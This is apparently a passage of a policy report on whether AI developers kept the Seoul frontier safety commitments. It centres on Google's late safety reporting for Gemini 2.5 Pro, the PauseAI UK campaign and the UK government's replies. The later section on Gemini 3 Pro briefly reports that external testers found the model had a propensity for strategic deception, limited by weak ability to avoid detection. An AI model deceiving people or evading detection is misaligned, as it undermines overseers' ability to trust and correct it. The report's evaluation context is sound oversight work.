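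The French government had other aims for the summit, which it had renamed the AI Action Summit. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets "action" as the adoption of AI. Discussion of frontier risks moved to side events. The day before the opening, President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would receive €109 billion in private investment in AI infrastructure, according to *The Paris Summit*, from the Brussels think tank EPC. EPC found no substantial commitments to AI safety in the final declaration, which names science, solutions and policy standards as its principles (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025).

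France's interest in investment explains well enough why the programme had no session on which companies had published safety frameworks. Such a session would also have embarrassed Mistral, the host country's best-known AI company and one of four original signatories that had not published one, but there is no evidence that this influenced the programme.

Hersey (2025), in *Paris AI Summit sees shift in focus to growth over safety*, reported from the opening day that speakers found the results of companies' voluntary pledges to report on AI risks patchy and discussed how the various pledges were complicating matters for developers. This was a complaint about the number of reporting schemes and did not amount to asking particular companies for a missing document.

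Much of the press commentary was about the summit's change of direction. Hersey (2025), in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, described a "stark downgrading" of safety and noted that the United States and Britain had refused to sign the declaration. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to CSIS. A Taipei Times column (2025) argued that the summit should have turned the Bletchley and Seoul promises into requirements to run safety tests before release and share the results. Wiggers's article in May, which examined a single company, was much closer to the scrutiny that might have made the deadline matter.

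### No official list of who delivered

The UK government updated its public page on the Seoul commitments in the week before the Paris summit, but only to add the four new signatories. As of June 2026, that was still the page's most recent change. It lists the companies that made the commitments without showing which of them kept them. The British technology ministry did not respond when MLex asked for comment on the new signatories.

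Britain, South Korea and France do not seem to have published a list of which developers had delivered their safety frameworks. Doing so would have taken little work, since METR did it with a web page. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, relies instead on the Midas Project's tracker for the outcome of the deadline.

On 7 February the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched an official tool for reporting on a separate code of conduct that the G7 countries had drawn up. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported the tool, and all five met the Paris deadline. The tool would not have exposed the companies that had published nothing, because it was voluntary and they could decline to use it.

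## Models released before their safety reports, spring and summer 2025

Google met the Paris deadline for safety frameworks nine months early. On 25 March 2025, six weeks after the summit, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public. The release started the best-documented dispute over the Seoul commitments. Google published the model card 22 days later, and its results on dangerous capabilities 12 days after that. Critics accused Google of breaking its commitments, which Google denied. Google has a good defence to most of the accusation because the Seoul text sets so few dates. Its defence is much weaker on the charge that it failed to explain what part outsiders had played in testing the model.

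### Gemini 2.5 Pro from launch to full report

In *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025), the chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, announced the model as Google's most intelligent and wrote that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". He called the release "experimental" and did not mention safety tests. At first, only paying subscribers could use the model in the Gemini app, though developers could also use it through the Google AI Studio website. Within days, Google opened it to the app's hundreds of millions of free users, saying it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap", as TIME later reported. Google listed this wider release among the month's achievements in *The latest AI news we announced in March*.

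On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a safety report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had already run safety tests but had not yet published a report because it considered the release experimental, according to TIME's summary of the interview. She said Google used such releases to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it before the production launch, when the company would publish a model card.

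Google began selling access to the model at about the same time, though it had still not published a model card. *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Pro* announced the model's move into "public preview", which let developers pay for higher usage limits while the experimental version stayed free. The technology news site The Decoder covered the change before 9 April and quoted Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, calling the model "our most in demand".

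In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, published in Fortune on 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) argued that Google had reneged on promises made at the White House, to the G7 and at Seoul. Google had not answered their question about whether the model had been tested by AISI, which had tested earlier Gemini models, or by its American counterpart.

The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April. It was eight pages long, including the cover, and mostly covered how Google built the model and how it scored on benchmarks. The safety results were five automated scores, each given only as a change from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. The scores showed that the new model broke Google's content rules less often than the old one, but not how often it broke them. Google listed tests under its Frontier Safety Framework among those it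 had used, but gave no results from them and promised a report on dangerous capabilities "soon". The card did not mention outside testers.

Google added the missing results on 28 April, in an update that brought the card to 17 pages. TIME reported that Google had found significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The update also mentioned external testers for the first time, without naming them.

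A further update to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 9 May, compares the model with Google's "critical capability levels", the points at which its framework treats a model as a significant risk unless it has extra safeguards. The model reached none of them, but it passed an early-warning mark for helping people carry out serious cyber-attacks, and Google thought a revision in the next few months might reach the critical level itself. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards. The public had been using the model for more than a month before Google published any of this information about its risks.

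Google released the full technical report in June. By 27 June, its model card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025), covered the generally available version and referred readers to that report for more detail.

### The charges, clause by clause

PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, made the most precise version of the accusation in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. The group accused Google of violating the "spirit" of Commitment I and "explicitly" violating Commitment VIII. Nolan and Kahn had also relied on Commitment VII and the preamble's list of best practices.

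**Commitment I** is a weak basis for the charge. PauseAI complained that Google published its first report almost a month late and left out external testing. But under this commitment, companies must assess models before deployment but need not publish the results, and they have to consider external evaluations only "as appropriate". Google said it had tested the model internally before release, and no public evidence contradicts that.

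Whether Google had finished testing for dangerous capabilities by 25 March is a more serious question under commitment I. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quote Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, as saying the thin April card suggested Google "still hasn't completed that testing even now".

Google's wording gives some support to this suspicion. The April card said that Google had held a range of evaluations "prior to release", and listed the Frontier Safety Framework tests among them. The May card dropped the words "prior to release" and moved the framework tests to a separate section, which said that tests of Gemini 2.0, the previous generation, had given Google confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Google may therefore have released the new model partly because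 of the old one's results, and tested the new one for these dangers afterwards. The change could also be ordinary editing. If Google did rely on the older model, whether it broke commitment I would depend on whether an inference from one model counts as an assessment of another. This argument is much better than PauseAI's, but nobody outside Google can prove that events happened this way.

**Commitment VII** supports a stronger charge. Google doesn't seem to have invoked either of the clause's exceptions to openness, which cover risky and commercially sensitive information. It told reporters that the information was coming and later published it, so the complaint is only about the delay. The clause sets no deadline. It must imply some limit, because a promise of openness would be worthless if a company could put it off forever, but reasonable people could set that limit at a day or at three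 months. Google clearly fell short by taking 34 days to publish results on the most dangerous capabilities, but it is doubtful that this breached the commitment.

The best-practice list includes the promise to report capabilities, limitations and uses. Google reported capabilities on the first day. It described limitations and suitable uses on 16 April, and by 9 May it had added a list of six kinds of harmful content it tries to stop its models from producing. This promise also has no deadline, so Google kept it with these later disclosures.

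The White House commitments of 2023 would have given the critics a better argument about the April model card's content. Nolan and Kahn quote a passage in which Google agreed to publish reports on major new models, including safety evaluations in areas such as dangerous capabilities, to the extent that it could responsibly disclose them. The April card contained no such results. Google published them less than two weeks later, so it evidently didn't think they were too dangerous to disclose.

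The critics' strongest argument under the Seoul text is based on Commitment VIII. Signatories promised to explain how outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models, or to say that none do. For 34 days, Google did neither for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It then acknowledged "third party external testers", but did not say who they were or whether any worked for a government.

In the May card's section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Google wrote that it was reporting only its internal tests. It also wrote that it did not run its own open-ended expert assessments of chemical risks, and that its external testers covered chemistry. Those testers were therefore doing some work on chemical weapons that Google was not, and the public could not find out who they were or what they had found.

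Google supplied most of this information in August, when 60 British parliamentarians were about to publish a letter of complaint. It told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but AISI had received the model only after its release on 25 March. TIME's article does not mention the American institute, which Fortune had also asked about and which belongs to Google's home government.

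Google could fairly argue that Commitment VIII doesn't require names. It could also argue that a company may explain its general practice once instead of repeating it for each model. Its silence about governments is harder to defend, because VIII lists governments first among the outsiders whose role a company should explain. Nolan and Kahn suggested that Google might have broken VIII by not answering their questions, but a company can keep VIII by publishing an explanation and has no duty to answer reporters.

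Google did not answer these charges one by one. In April a spokesperson called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". In August it told TIME and Fortune that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that its models underwent rigorous checks by AISI and others. The August statement is true but incomplete, because Google did not say when the checks took place, which was what the critics cared about.

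### Whether an experimental release is a deployment

Commitments I and IV depend on when a company deploys a model, but the Seoul text, as AGORA reproduces it, does not define deployment. Doshi treated the production launch as the relevant moment and everything earlier as a trial.

Google's *Gemini 2.5*, a later announcement, describes a real trial of this kind, in which trusted testers would give feedback on one part of the Gemini 2.5 line before the company made it widely available. By contrast, anyone could use Gemini 2.5 Pro free of charge by early April. Labelling it "experimental" in a menu would not have stopped someone from using it to help carry out a cyber-attack, if it had been capable of that.

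Google's labels make the distinction harder to defend, because the experimental model and the first preview were the same model under two names. Google opened the paid preview before 9 April but, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app moves 2.5 Flash and Pro into ‘preview’* (2025), kept the "experimental" label in the app until 8 May. In a footnote to the card of 9 May, Google explained that the model it had previously called "Preview" was now called "Experimental (03-25)".

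Doshi's rule also doesn't match what Google did. If the paid preview was the production launch, Google published the card at least a week late by its own standard. If the production launch was general availability in June, Google published the card in April, about two months before it had to.

OpenAI had treated a similar release differently a month before. It called GPT-4.5 a "research preview" but evidently regarded a preview as a deployment. The system card announcing the release, dated 27 February, describes safety evaluations carried out "prior to deployment" (OpenAI, 2025).

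The definition of deployment matters less for the lateness of Google's card than the argument in the press suggested, because the Seoul text sets no date for a card whether or not the model is deployed. It matters a great deal for testing, because the only unconditional requirement in Commitment I is to assess a model before deploying it. If an experimental release doesn't count as deployment, a company could let the whole public use a model for months before assessing it and still comply. Google never claimed it could do this, and said it had tested the model before releasing it. The definition also affects the answer on AISI, which may have had pre-deployment access if Google deployed the model in June but did not if Google deployed it in March.

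In their letter, the parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as the point at which the public can use a model (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). This is the sensible definition because public access makes misuse possible. A developer can still run a real trial with a limited group.

### Other releases with late, thin or missing reports

Google was not the only signatory to release a model in 2025 without a full safety report. The cases differ in ways that affect how well each company can defend itself.

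| Model | Released | Safety document | Company's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's deep research | February 2025 | System card 22 days later | It had tested the tool before launch |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Card 22 days later, dangerous-capability results after 34 days | The release was experimental |
| Meta's Llama 4 | By early April 2025 | Short model card | None reported |
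| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | No technical safety report planned | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | None by late August, according to TIME | None reported |

The closest parallel to Gemini is OpenAI's deep research, a tool that searches the web over many steps, reads files and runs code. It used an early version of OpenAI's o3 model. In the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), dated 25 February, OpenAI wrote that it had done rigorous safety testing before making the tool available to Pro users, who are paying subscribers. Like Google's similar statement, this answers a charge under Commitment I, but it doesn't explain why the public had to wait three weeks for the results. OpenAI was clearly able to publish a card at launch, because it did so for GPT-4.5 two days after the deep research card.

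Kahn and Nolan reported that OpenAI would not publish a technical safety report for GPT-4.1 because its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. Scores in Google's May card support that comparison. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, GPT-4.1 scored 5.4% and o3 scored 20.3%. On a test of repairing real software, GPT-4.1 scored 54.6% and o3 scored 69.1%. GPT-4.1 therefore probably fell outside the Seoul definition of frontier AI, so the commitments would not have applied to it.

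Whether the definition should allow this is a separate question. OpenAI promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, for which it had published a safety evaluation. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that GPT-4o had posed certain risks below OpenAI's threshold, and that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 exceeded it. A defender of OpenAI could reply that o3 was the stronger model and had its own report, so any danger from greater capability should have shown up there first. That argument is reasonable for capability but less reassuring about safeguards, because it can still be easier to get harmful answers from a weaker model.

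Meta's Llama 4 shows that a deadline alone would not have solved the problem. Meta had already published a model card when Fortune first complained about Google. Kahn and Nolan found it similar in length and detail to Google's card of 16 April, and safety experts criticised it for the same reasons. Little in the Seoul text supports their criticism, because it doesn't specify how much a company must write.

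xAI has the weakest position of the four companies. A late card at least lets outsiders check afterwards what a company tested, and OpenAI gave a reason for not writing one for GPT-4.1. TIME reported at the end of August that xAI had yet to release any safety report for Grok 4, which it had launched in July. Without one, outsiders had no way to judge whether xAI had assessed the model before release as Commitment I requires. Nor did xAI have a final framework at the time of the launch.

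### What the criticism changed

Most of the pressure on Google in the spring came from reporters and a few outside experts. Bankston called the April card "meager" and described a race to the bottom on safety and transparency. He also objected to Google's plan to publish only one detailed technical report per model family. Developers often adapt a model for a purpose such as coding, and one report may not cover both versions because they can behave very differently. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Fortune that nobody would accept a car or plane whose maker planned to look into safety after bringing it to market.

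Fortune's two April articles quote nobody from a rival developer. OpenAI and Meta had faced similar complaints that spring, so their staff would have found it awkward to criticise Google.

No company appears to have delayed a release because of the complaints. Google released the next version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 6 May, which Kilpatrick (2025) told developers in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* was "a couple of weeks early". It updated the model card three days after the release, compared with 22 days for the previous version.

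For the May version, Google reran only some of its cyber-attack tests, an area where the March version had crossed the early-warning mark. It found that the May version had not reached the critical level. For the other dangerous capabilities, it relied on the March version's results. This is a sensible use of limited testing time if the two versions are similar, and Google at least published which tests it had and hadn't repeated.

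The criticism may have led Google to publish the first model card sooner. The card came out a week after Fortune's article and about two months before the model became generally available, although Doshi had tied its release to the production launch. But Google had told Fortune on 2 April that a report was coming, and the card's benchmark results date from March, so the company may have been finishing it anyway. It is equally unclear whether criticism led Google to publish the results on dangerous capabilities, because Google had already promised them when Bankston complained that they were missing.

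The articles did not lead Google to answer the question about AISI that Fortune had asked in April. Google updated the card at least three times and published a full technical report before it answered in August, when the parliamentarians' letter was about to come out.

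## The campaign against Google DeepMind and the letter from 60 parliamentarians

PauseAI UK, the British branch of the campaign group PauseAI, organised the parliamentarians' letter. It first protested at Google DeepMind's London office, and its volunteers then emailed their MPs. By the end of August 2025, 60 politicians had signed the letter, whose complaint had previously interested only reporters and specialists. The campaign got Google to disclose that AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release. Google later reported on new models much faster and named some of its outside testers. However, it does not appear to have explicitly accepted any of the letter's requests, and the evidence that the campaign changed its conduct is weak.

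### The protest at King's Cross

PauseAI wants a moratorium on frontier AI until developers can show that advanced systems will be safe. For this campaign it chose a much smaller demand, which it summed up on its protest page as "Stick to your commitments". Even people who think a moratorium is absurd can still agree that a company should keep its commitments.

The protest took place on Monday 30 June 2025, straight after a training conference that brought about 60 PauseAI volunteers to London from around the world. The organisers said in their invitation to the conference, PauseAI UK's *PauseCon London 2025* (2025), that they hoped the protest would attract the attention of the public, the media and British politicians. The protesters staged a mock trial of Google outside the DeepMind offices, according to Loubser's local newspaper report, *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*.

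PauseAI's event page lists 129 attendees, though this may be a count of registrations. That is small for a London demonstration, but *One Year of PauseAI UK* (Miller, 2026) reports that the group's largest earlier protest drew fewer than 50 people. Joseph Miller, the group's director, held its first King's Cross protest in 2023 with one other person.

Some protesters had concerns other than paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments. One protester, who had flown in from Philadelphia, told Loubser that AI would kill "every single person you've ever met". Others talked about law graduates and call-centre workers losing their jobs. Google DeepMind responded with a general statement about developing AI safely and continuing to "evolve our model testing and reporting". The statement did not mention Gemini or Seoul, and the company had given the same newspaper the same wording before the protest.

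### An early overstatement

In the first version of its event page, PauseAI misstated Google's promise, writing that the company had pledged to test its models "with independent third-party evaluators before release". Commitment I required Google to assess its models before deployment, but to consider outsiders' evaluations only "as appropriate". Three days before the protest, the error appeared in the local press, where Foot's *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI* reported the group's claim that Google and other companies had promised to let independent bodies test models before release.

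PauseAI later rewrote the page, restoring the words "as appropriate" and changing its demand to match. It had originally asked Google to "conduct proper external testing" before releasing models, which Google had never promised without qualification. Now it asked for timely reports on whatever testing Google did before deployment. PauseAI also added "at least in spirit" to its claim that Google appeared to have violated its White House and G7 commitments.

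These were real improvements, but the page still contained the statement "No external evaluation". Google had acknowledged external testers in April. Nobody outside the company knew whether they had worked on the model before its release, so PauseAI could fairly have complained that it had no evidence of external testing before release, but not that there had been none.

### The letter and its three requests

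PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), published on 29 August and addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, is more carefully worded than the first protest page. It includes the "as appropriate" qualifier and bases its main charge on Commitment VIII, which covers explaining what part outsiders play in testing. Google's defence is weakest on this commitment. The signatories called the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without that explanation "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public".

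They also objected that Google had released the model without a safety report and that the first model card gave no substantive detail about external evaluations. Google had refused to tell journalists whether AISI was involved. They rejected the "experimental" label as an excuse, arguing that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense".

The letter exaggerates in places. It says the model card came a month after the release, but the gap was 22 days. It also describes Google as "among the first to abandon" the Seoul standards. Google had met the Paris deadline for publishing a framework, while six other signatories still had not published one by August 2025, more than six months after that deadline. Google was an early and prominent case of late reporting, but it was far from the first company to fall short.

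The signatories made three requests of Google DeepMind:

1. Define "deployment" so that a model counts as deployed once it is publicly accessible.
2. Publish a specific timeline for releasing safety evaluation reports on all future models.
3. State for each release which government agencies and independent third parties are testing the model, and exactly when.

All three requests go further than the Seoul text, which doesn't define deployment, sets no deadline for model reports and doesn't require companies to name testers. The signatories accused Google of breaking the commitments, but they mostly asked it to fill the gaps in them. A company could refuse every request and still argue that it was complying. But if Google had agreed, outsiders could have checked its promises without relying on its answers to reporters.

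The letter asks for neither legislation nor a pause, although PauseAI wanted both. In the letter's background document, PauseAI said one reason to hold Google accountable was to help future AI regulation pass, and Miller told TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working". Leaving out these aims probably made the letter easier to sign for politicians who disagree about regulation.

### Who signed

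The letter had 60 signatories when it came out, and the list has since grown to 63. They come from more than ten parties and include 14 MPs, 20 peers and two bishops. The other 27 sit in the Scottish Parliament, the Welsh Senedd or the Northern Ireland Assembly. Four civil society organisations also supported the letter.

The best-known signatories include Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. Browne warned of "a dangerous race" if leading companies treated the commitments as optional. Kidron addressed the dispute more directly, saying that voluntary promises work only if people can see the timeline and know who did the testing. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, asked TIME how much of Google's investment in AI was going into public safety and how much into computing power.

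The signatories came from a wide range of parties, which made the complaint difficult to dismiss as the view of one faction. But the headlines about "60 U.K. lawmakers" may have suggested that the signatories had more power at Westminster than they did. More than two-fifths belong to devolved legislatures, which cannot pass laws for the whole country, and the 14 MPs are about 2% of the House of Commons. Only three of those MPs were from Labour, the governing party, so ministers faced little pressure from their own side.

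PauseAI UK's volunteers obtained these signatures largely by writing to their own representatives, which took few resources and gave the politicians a local reason to pay attention. The signatures don't show how closely each politician had read the Seoul text, and some may simply have agreed that Google should be more open.

### What TIME found out about AISI's access

PauseAI UK gave the letter to TIME before publication, and TIME's reporter asked Google again about government testing. This time Google answered that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI, but only after the public release on 25 March.

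The signatories had complained that they did not know whether AISI had taken part. They now learned that AISI had taken no part before the release, when its findings could have delayed the model or led Google to add safeguards. This is Google's own account, and the company did not say how long after the release AISI received the model.

The Seoul commitments leave the use of outside evaluations to the company's judgement, so giving AISI late access did not breach them. But it is hard to reconcile with the "early or priority access" to Google DeepMind's models that Rishi Sunak had announced in June 2023. Google had also let AISI test Gemini Ultra before its launch, so the late access to Gemini 2.5 Pro was a step backwards.

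Google did not concede any of this. Its spokesperson told TIME that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments", and gave the same answer to Nolan, who covered the letter for Fortune. This statement addressed the accusation, which the June statement had not done.

The coverage also contained two errors that others may repeat. Both articles date the Seoul summit to February 2024, but it took place in May. Both also say companies had promised to "publicly report" their risk assessments, but in the Seoul text that phrase applies to a model's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. Readers of either article would have thought Google had broken a much more definite promise than the one it made.

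### Was Google the right target?

Some people who work on AI safety disliked the letter. One critic argued that Google was at worst the third-best company at publishing the results of its safety tests, and that Meta and xAI were far behind. xAI's record supports this, since it had released Grok 4 in July without a safety report.

Miller told TIME that PauseAI was concerned about the other companies too and had chosen Google because it was nearby. PauseAI UK could protest outside the company's London headquarters, and British politicians could expect an answer from it. Defenders of the campaign added that Meta and xAI already had bad reputations on safety, whereas most people thought well of Google DeepMind and didn't know about its shortfall.

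If damage to reputation is the only penalty, it makes sense to pressure a company with a good reputation. But companies with worse records then escape attention, and a developer might conclude that promising little and ignoring reporters is safer than trying to be respectable. PauseAI could have reduced this problem by comparing Google with the other companies in the letter, but that would also have weakened the charge.

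The same critic thought the charge itself was exaggerated, because a promise to report a model's capabilities does not set a date for the report. The reply was that most people would take such a promise to mean reporting in time to be useful, and that a company shouldn't benefit from an assumption it knows the public will make. If Google had wanted two months to report, it could have said so when it signed.

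This reply is persuasive about what Google should have done, but less so as a reading of the text, because the companies and governments set a deadline for frameworks and could have set one for reports on models. The critic eventually accepted that Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5, but did not care much about those commitments.

This reflected a disagreement about what reports are for. The critic believed that most of the danger comes from models that companies use internally before release, and that public release is therefore a poor time to demand information. A strict same-day deadline could also make safety staff rush their tests or neglect more important work. The critic preferred to give companies a month after release.

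One defender of the letter agreed that the month's delay in publishing the report was not the main problem, but worried it was a sign that Google had broken its promise to test the model thoroughly before release. That is a better reason to care about the dates than the one most of the press coverage gave, although Google said it had tested the model before releasing it.

Some defenders went too far in the other direction by reasoning that if AISI had no early access, other outside testers almost certainly had none either. Google has never said when Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, the three outside testers it named to TIME, received Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company might well give a model to a contractor under a confidentiality agreement before giving it to a government.

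### What Google did with its next models

Google's next major release was Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025. Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* described the model as a "preview", and the company made it available across its products the same day. Google had used similar labels for Gemini 2.5 Pro, when safety information took a long time to appear. This time it published a model card and a separate report on severe risks in the same month as the release. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted the safety report in its launch coverage, so Google seems to have published it on the first day.

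Google therefore did roughly what the letter asked on the definition of deployment, without adopting its wording. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) ties the company's tests for dangerous capabilities to the "first external deployment" of a new frontier model. Google's conduct suggests that it counts a public preview as external deployment. But "external deployment" does not mean the same thing as "publicly accessible", so Google could still dispute the next borderline case.

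Google has improved the timing of its reports but doesn't seem to have published a **timetable**. Its reports on Gemini 3 Pro came out promptly and were much better than the single detailed report per model family that it had planned in May. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) followed in February 2026. With no announced timetable, Google could go back to reporting late without breaking any promise about dates.

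Google gave the public much more information about outside testing but was slow to name the testers. For Gemini 3 Pro, it described outside tests on weapons, cyber-attacks, extremism, sabotage and deception, and summarised the findings. Some testers sent the model about 75,000 prompts on extremism and harms to democracy. Others found that it had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google judged this very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not good enough at avoiding detection.

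This is much better than the single vague mention of external testers in April. It also answers one of the critics' suspicions, because Google wrote that the findings had informed its decision on whether the model reached a critical level. The testers had used an earlier version that Google considered similar to the final one.

Yet the report calls the people who did these tests "third party evaluator(s)", so a reader could not tell how many organisations had been involved in each area. The report does name Panoplia Laboratories, which ran a laboratory trial on whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology, but that trial used earlier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. A commenter on the newsletter thezvi explained that publicly naming testers makes it possible to confirm the basic facts in a company's account of their work.

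Google named three of the testers a few weeks later, in a post on 11 December about a new research agreement with AISI. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) says that Apollo Research, Vaultis, Dreadnode "and more" had tested Google's models, including Gemini 3. It does not give dates or say which organisation tested what. It also says that Google had worked with AISI since November 2023 to test Google's "most capable models", again without dating the tests. Google thus met part of the third request, though in a post that readers of the safety report would have to know to look for.

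Miller has pointed out that AISI got access to Gemini 3 Pro before deployment, a couple of months after the letter, but he did not claim that the letter was the reason. The timing is consistent with that explanation, and a company that had just faced this complaint would have had an obvious motive to avoid another.

But Google might have published the Gemini 3 reports on time without the campaign, although the campaign probably made another embarrassing delay less attractive. Google had already updated its model card within three days of releasing the May version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, before the protest and almost four months before the letter. It also knew that California's law on frontier AI would take effect in January 2026. Google DeepMind's page about its safety framework still promises to involve outside parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves the company plenty of discretion.

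### Other campaigns that used the promises

Few campaigns have relied as heavily on the wording of a summit pledge as the one against Google DeepMind. Another was by The Midas Project, the watchdog that tracked the Paris deadline, which demanded the frameworks that companies had promised at Seoul. It got press coverage of xAI's missed deadline, and xAI published a final framework three months later, though the complaint may not have been the cause. The group has since based a complaint against OpenAI on Californian law.

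ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies British politicians, instead asked parliamentarians to support binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, and based its case on the government's own promise to introduce it. More than a hundred had signed by the end of 2025. ControlAI does not need to prove that a company broke a particular clause, so it avoids the argument about dates and definitions that Google had with PauseAI. It also directs its demand to the government, which can make a promise binding.

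PauseAI UK moved in the same direction. It proposed and helped organise a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025, where several MPs who had signed the letter spoke. By June 2026 it was seeking an amendment to a cyber-security bill so that AISI would hear about attacks that used AI in new ways. By then it had also launched a campaign for a law on AI developers' liability. Miller said the Google letter had "helped to establish our voice in British AI policy".

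The group held its next large London protest on 28 February 2026, shortly after the New Delhi summit, when more than 300 people marched past the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. According to PauseAI (2026), which organised the march with other groups, the protesters wanted the heads of AI companies to publicly support a pause in developing advanced AI. This would be a new commitment, far more demanding than anything the companies had agreed to at a summit, and the protest did not rely on the Seoul promises.

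Campaigners can do this work cheaply, but there is no guarantee they will continue. PauseAI UK spends about £100,000 a year on staff and activities, and in June 2026 Miller wrote that it had funding only until the end of that month.

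## How the governments that hosted the summits responded

In the summer of 2025, MPs asked the British government whether Google had kept the Seoul commitments, and the minister who replied did not answer the question. AISI has since tested some of the most important new models before their release. However, it has no legal right of access to any of them, and in September 2026 it did not get access to one. The government promised in January 2025 to legislate for AISI and still had no law on frontier AI in November 2026. The other hosts had less to do with the dispute. France had already left the framework deadline out of the Paris programme, and India obtained new promises on other subjects.

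### Three questions about Google

On 24 June 2025, six days before PauseAI's protest, an MP asked whether the technology secretary would talk to Google about its compliance with the Seoul commitments. Two more questions followed on 2 July, about what assessment he had made of Google's compliance for Gemini 2.5 Pro and what he was doing to help ensure that every signatory honoured its commitments.

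Feryal Clark, then a junior minister in the technology department, answered the first question on 2 July. She wrote that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" (Clark, 2025, *Google*). She said AISI was talking to all the major developers, including Google DeepMind, about how they were implementing their safety frameworks. She also welcomed Google's latest framework, which covered the risk of deception by AI models, and the company's plans to publish safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

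On 7 July she gave the same answer, including a typing error, to the question about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Her answer about the other signatories, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, was the same text without the references to Google.

None of the three answers contains an assessment of Google's compliance or an admission that the government had not made one. Clark welcomed Google's new plans when she was asked about its earlier promises. She came closest to addressing the complaint when she mentioned AISI's discussions, but those were about frameworks, and the complaint was about Google's reporting on a model.

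In the minister's defence, the Seoul text doesn't make any government the judge of compliance, and she could not have done anything about a breach if she had accused Google of one. But she could have established whether AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro before the public did, because AISI was part of her department. AISI had not received it, and the public learned this from Google almost two months later.

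### Why AISI got Gemini 3 early

AISI did get access to Gemini 3 before its release in November 2025. In January 2026, an MP stated this as fact in a question and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given equivalent access to their latest models. Kanishka Narayan, a minister in the department since September 2025, did not dispute the point about Gemini, but replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models AISI was testing or could access, because of commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament).

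The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had asked for roughly the opposite in May 2024, when it wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access. The government also did not follow its own rule for long. Narayan told MPs in July 2026 that AISI was getting pre-deployment access to recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In September the Cabinet Office volunteered that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

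Ministers were evidently willing to discuss access when a developer had granted it. Narayan's July list did not include xAI or Meta, the other two companies in the January question. They may have refused access, or AISI may not have asked for it. The public cannot tell which when the government names only the companies that cooperated.

It is tempting to credit the parliamentarians' letter for the early access to Gemini 3, because Google released the model less than three months after the letter. But there are other good explanations:

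- Google had already let AISI test Gemini Ultra before launch, so the late access to Gemini 2.5 Pro looks more like a lapse than a policy that the letter overturned.
- The government and Google DeepMind announced a research partnership on 11 December 2025, within weeks of the release. They were probably negotiating it while Google prepared Gemini 3, and it would have been awkward for Google to leave AISI out again. In the AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, AISI presented the agreement as the next step in two years of collaboration, which already included testing models.
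- OpenAI and Anthropic were also giving AISI early access by July 2026, and no parliamentarians' letter had accused them of breaking the Seoul commitments.

The existing relationship probably explains most of it. The letter may have made a second lapse more embarrassing for Google, but there is no public evidence that it changed the decision.

The partnership also doesn't guarantee that AISI will get the next model early. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a government whip, told the Lords in February 2026 that the partnership would give AISI "priority technical access" to Google DeepMind's frontier models (Parallel Parliament). "Priority" is a loose term, as it was in Sunak's announcement of June 2023.

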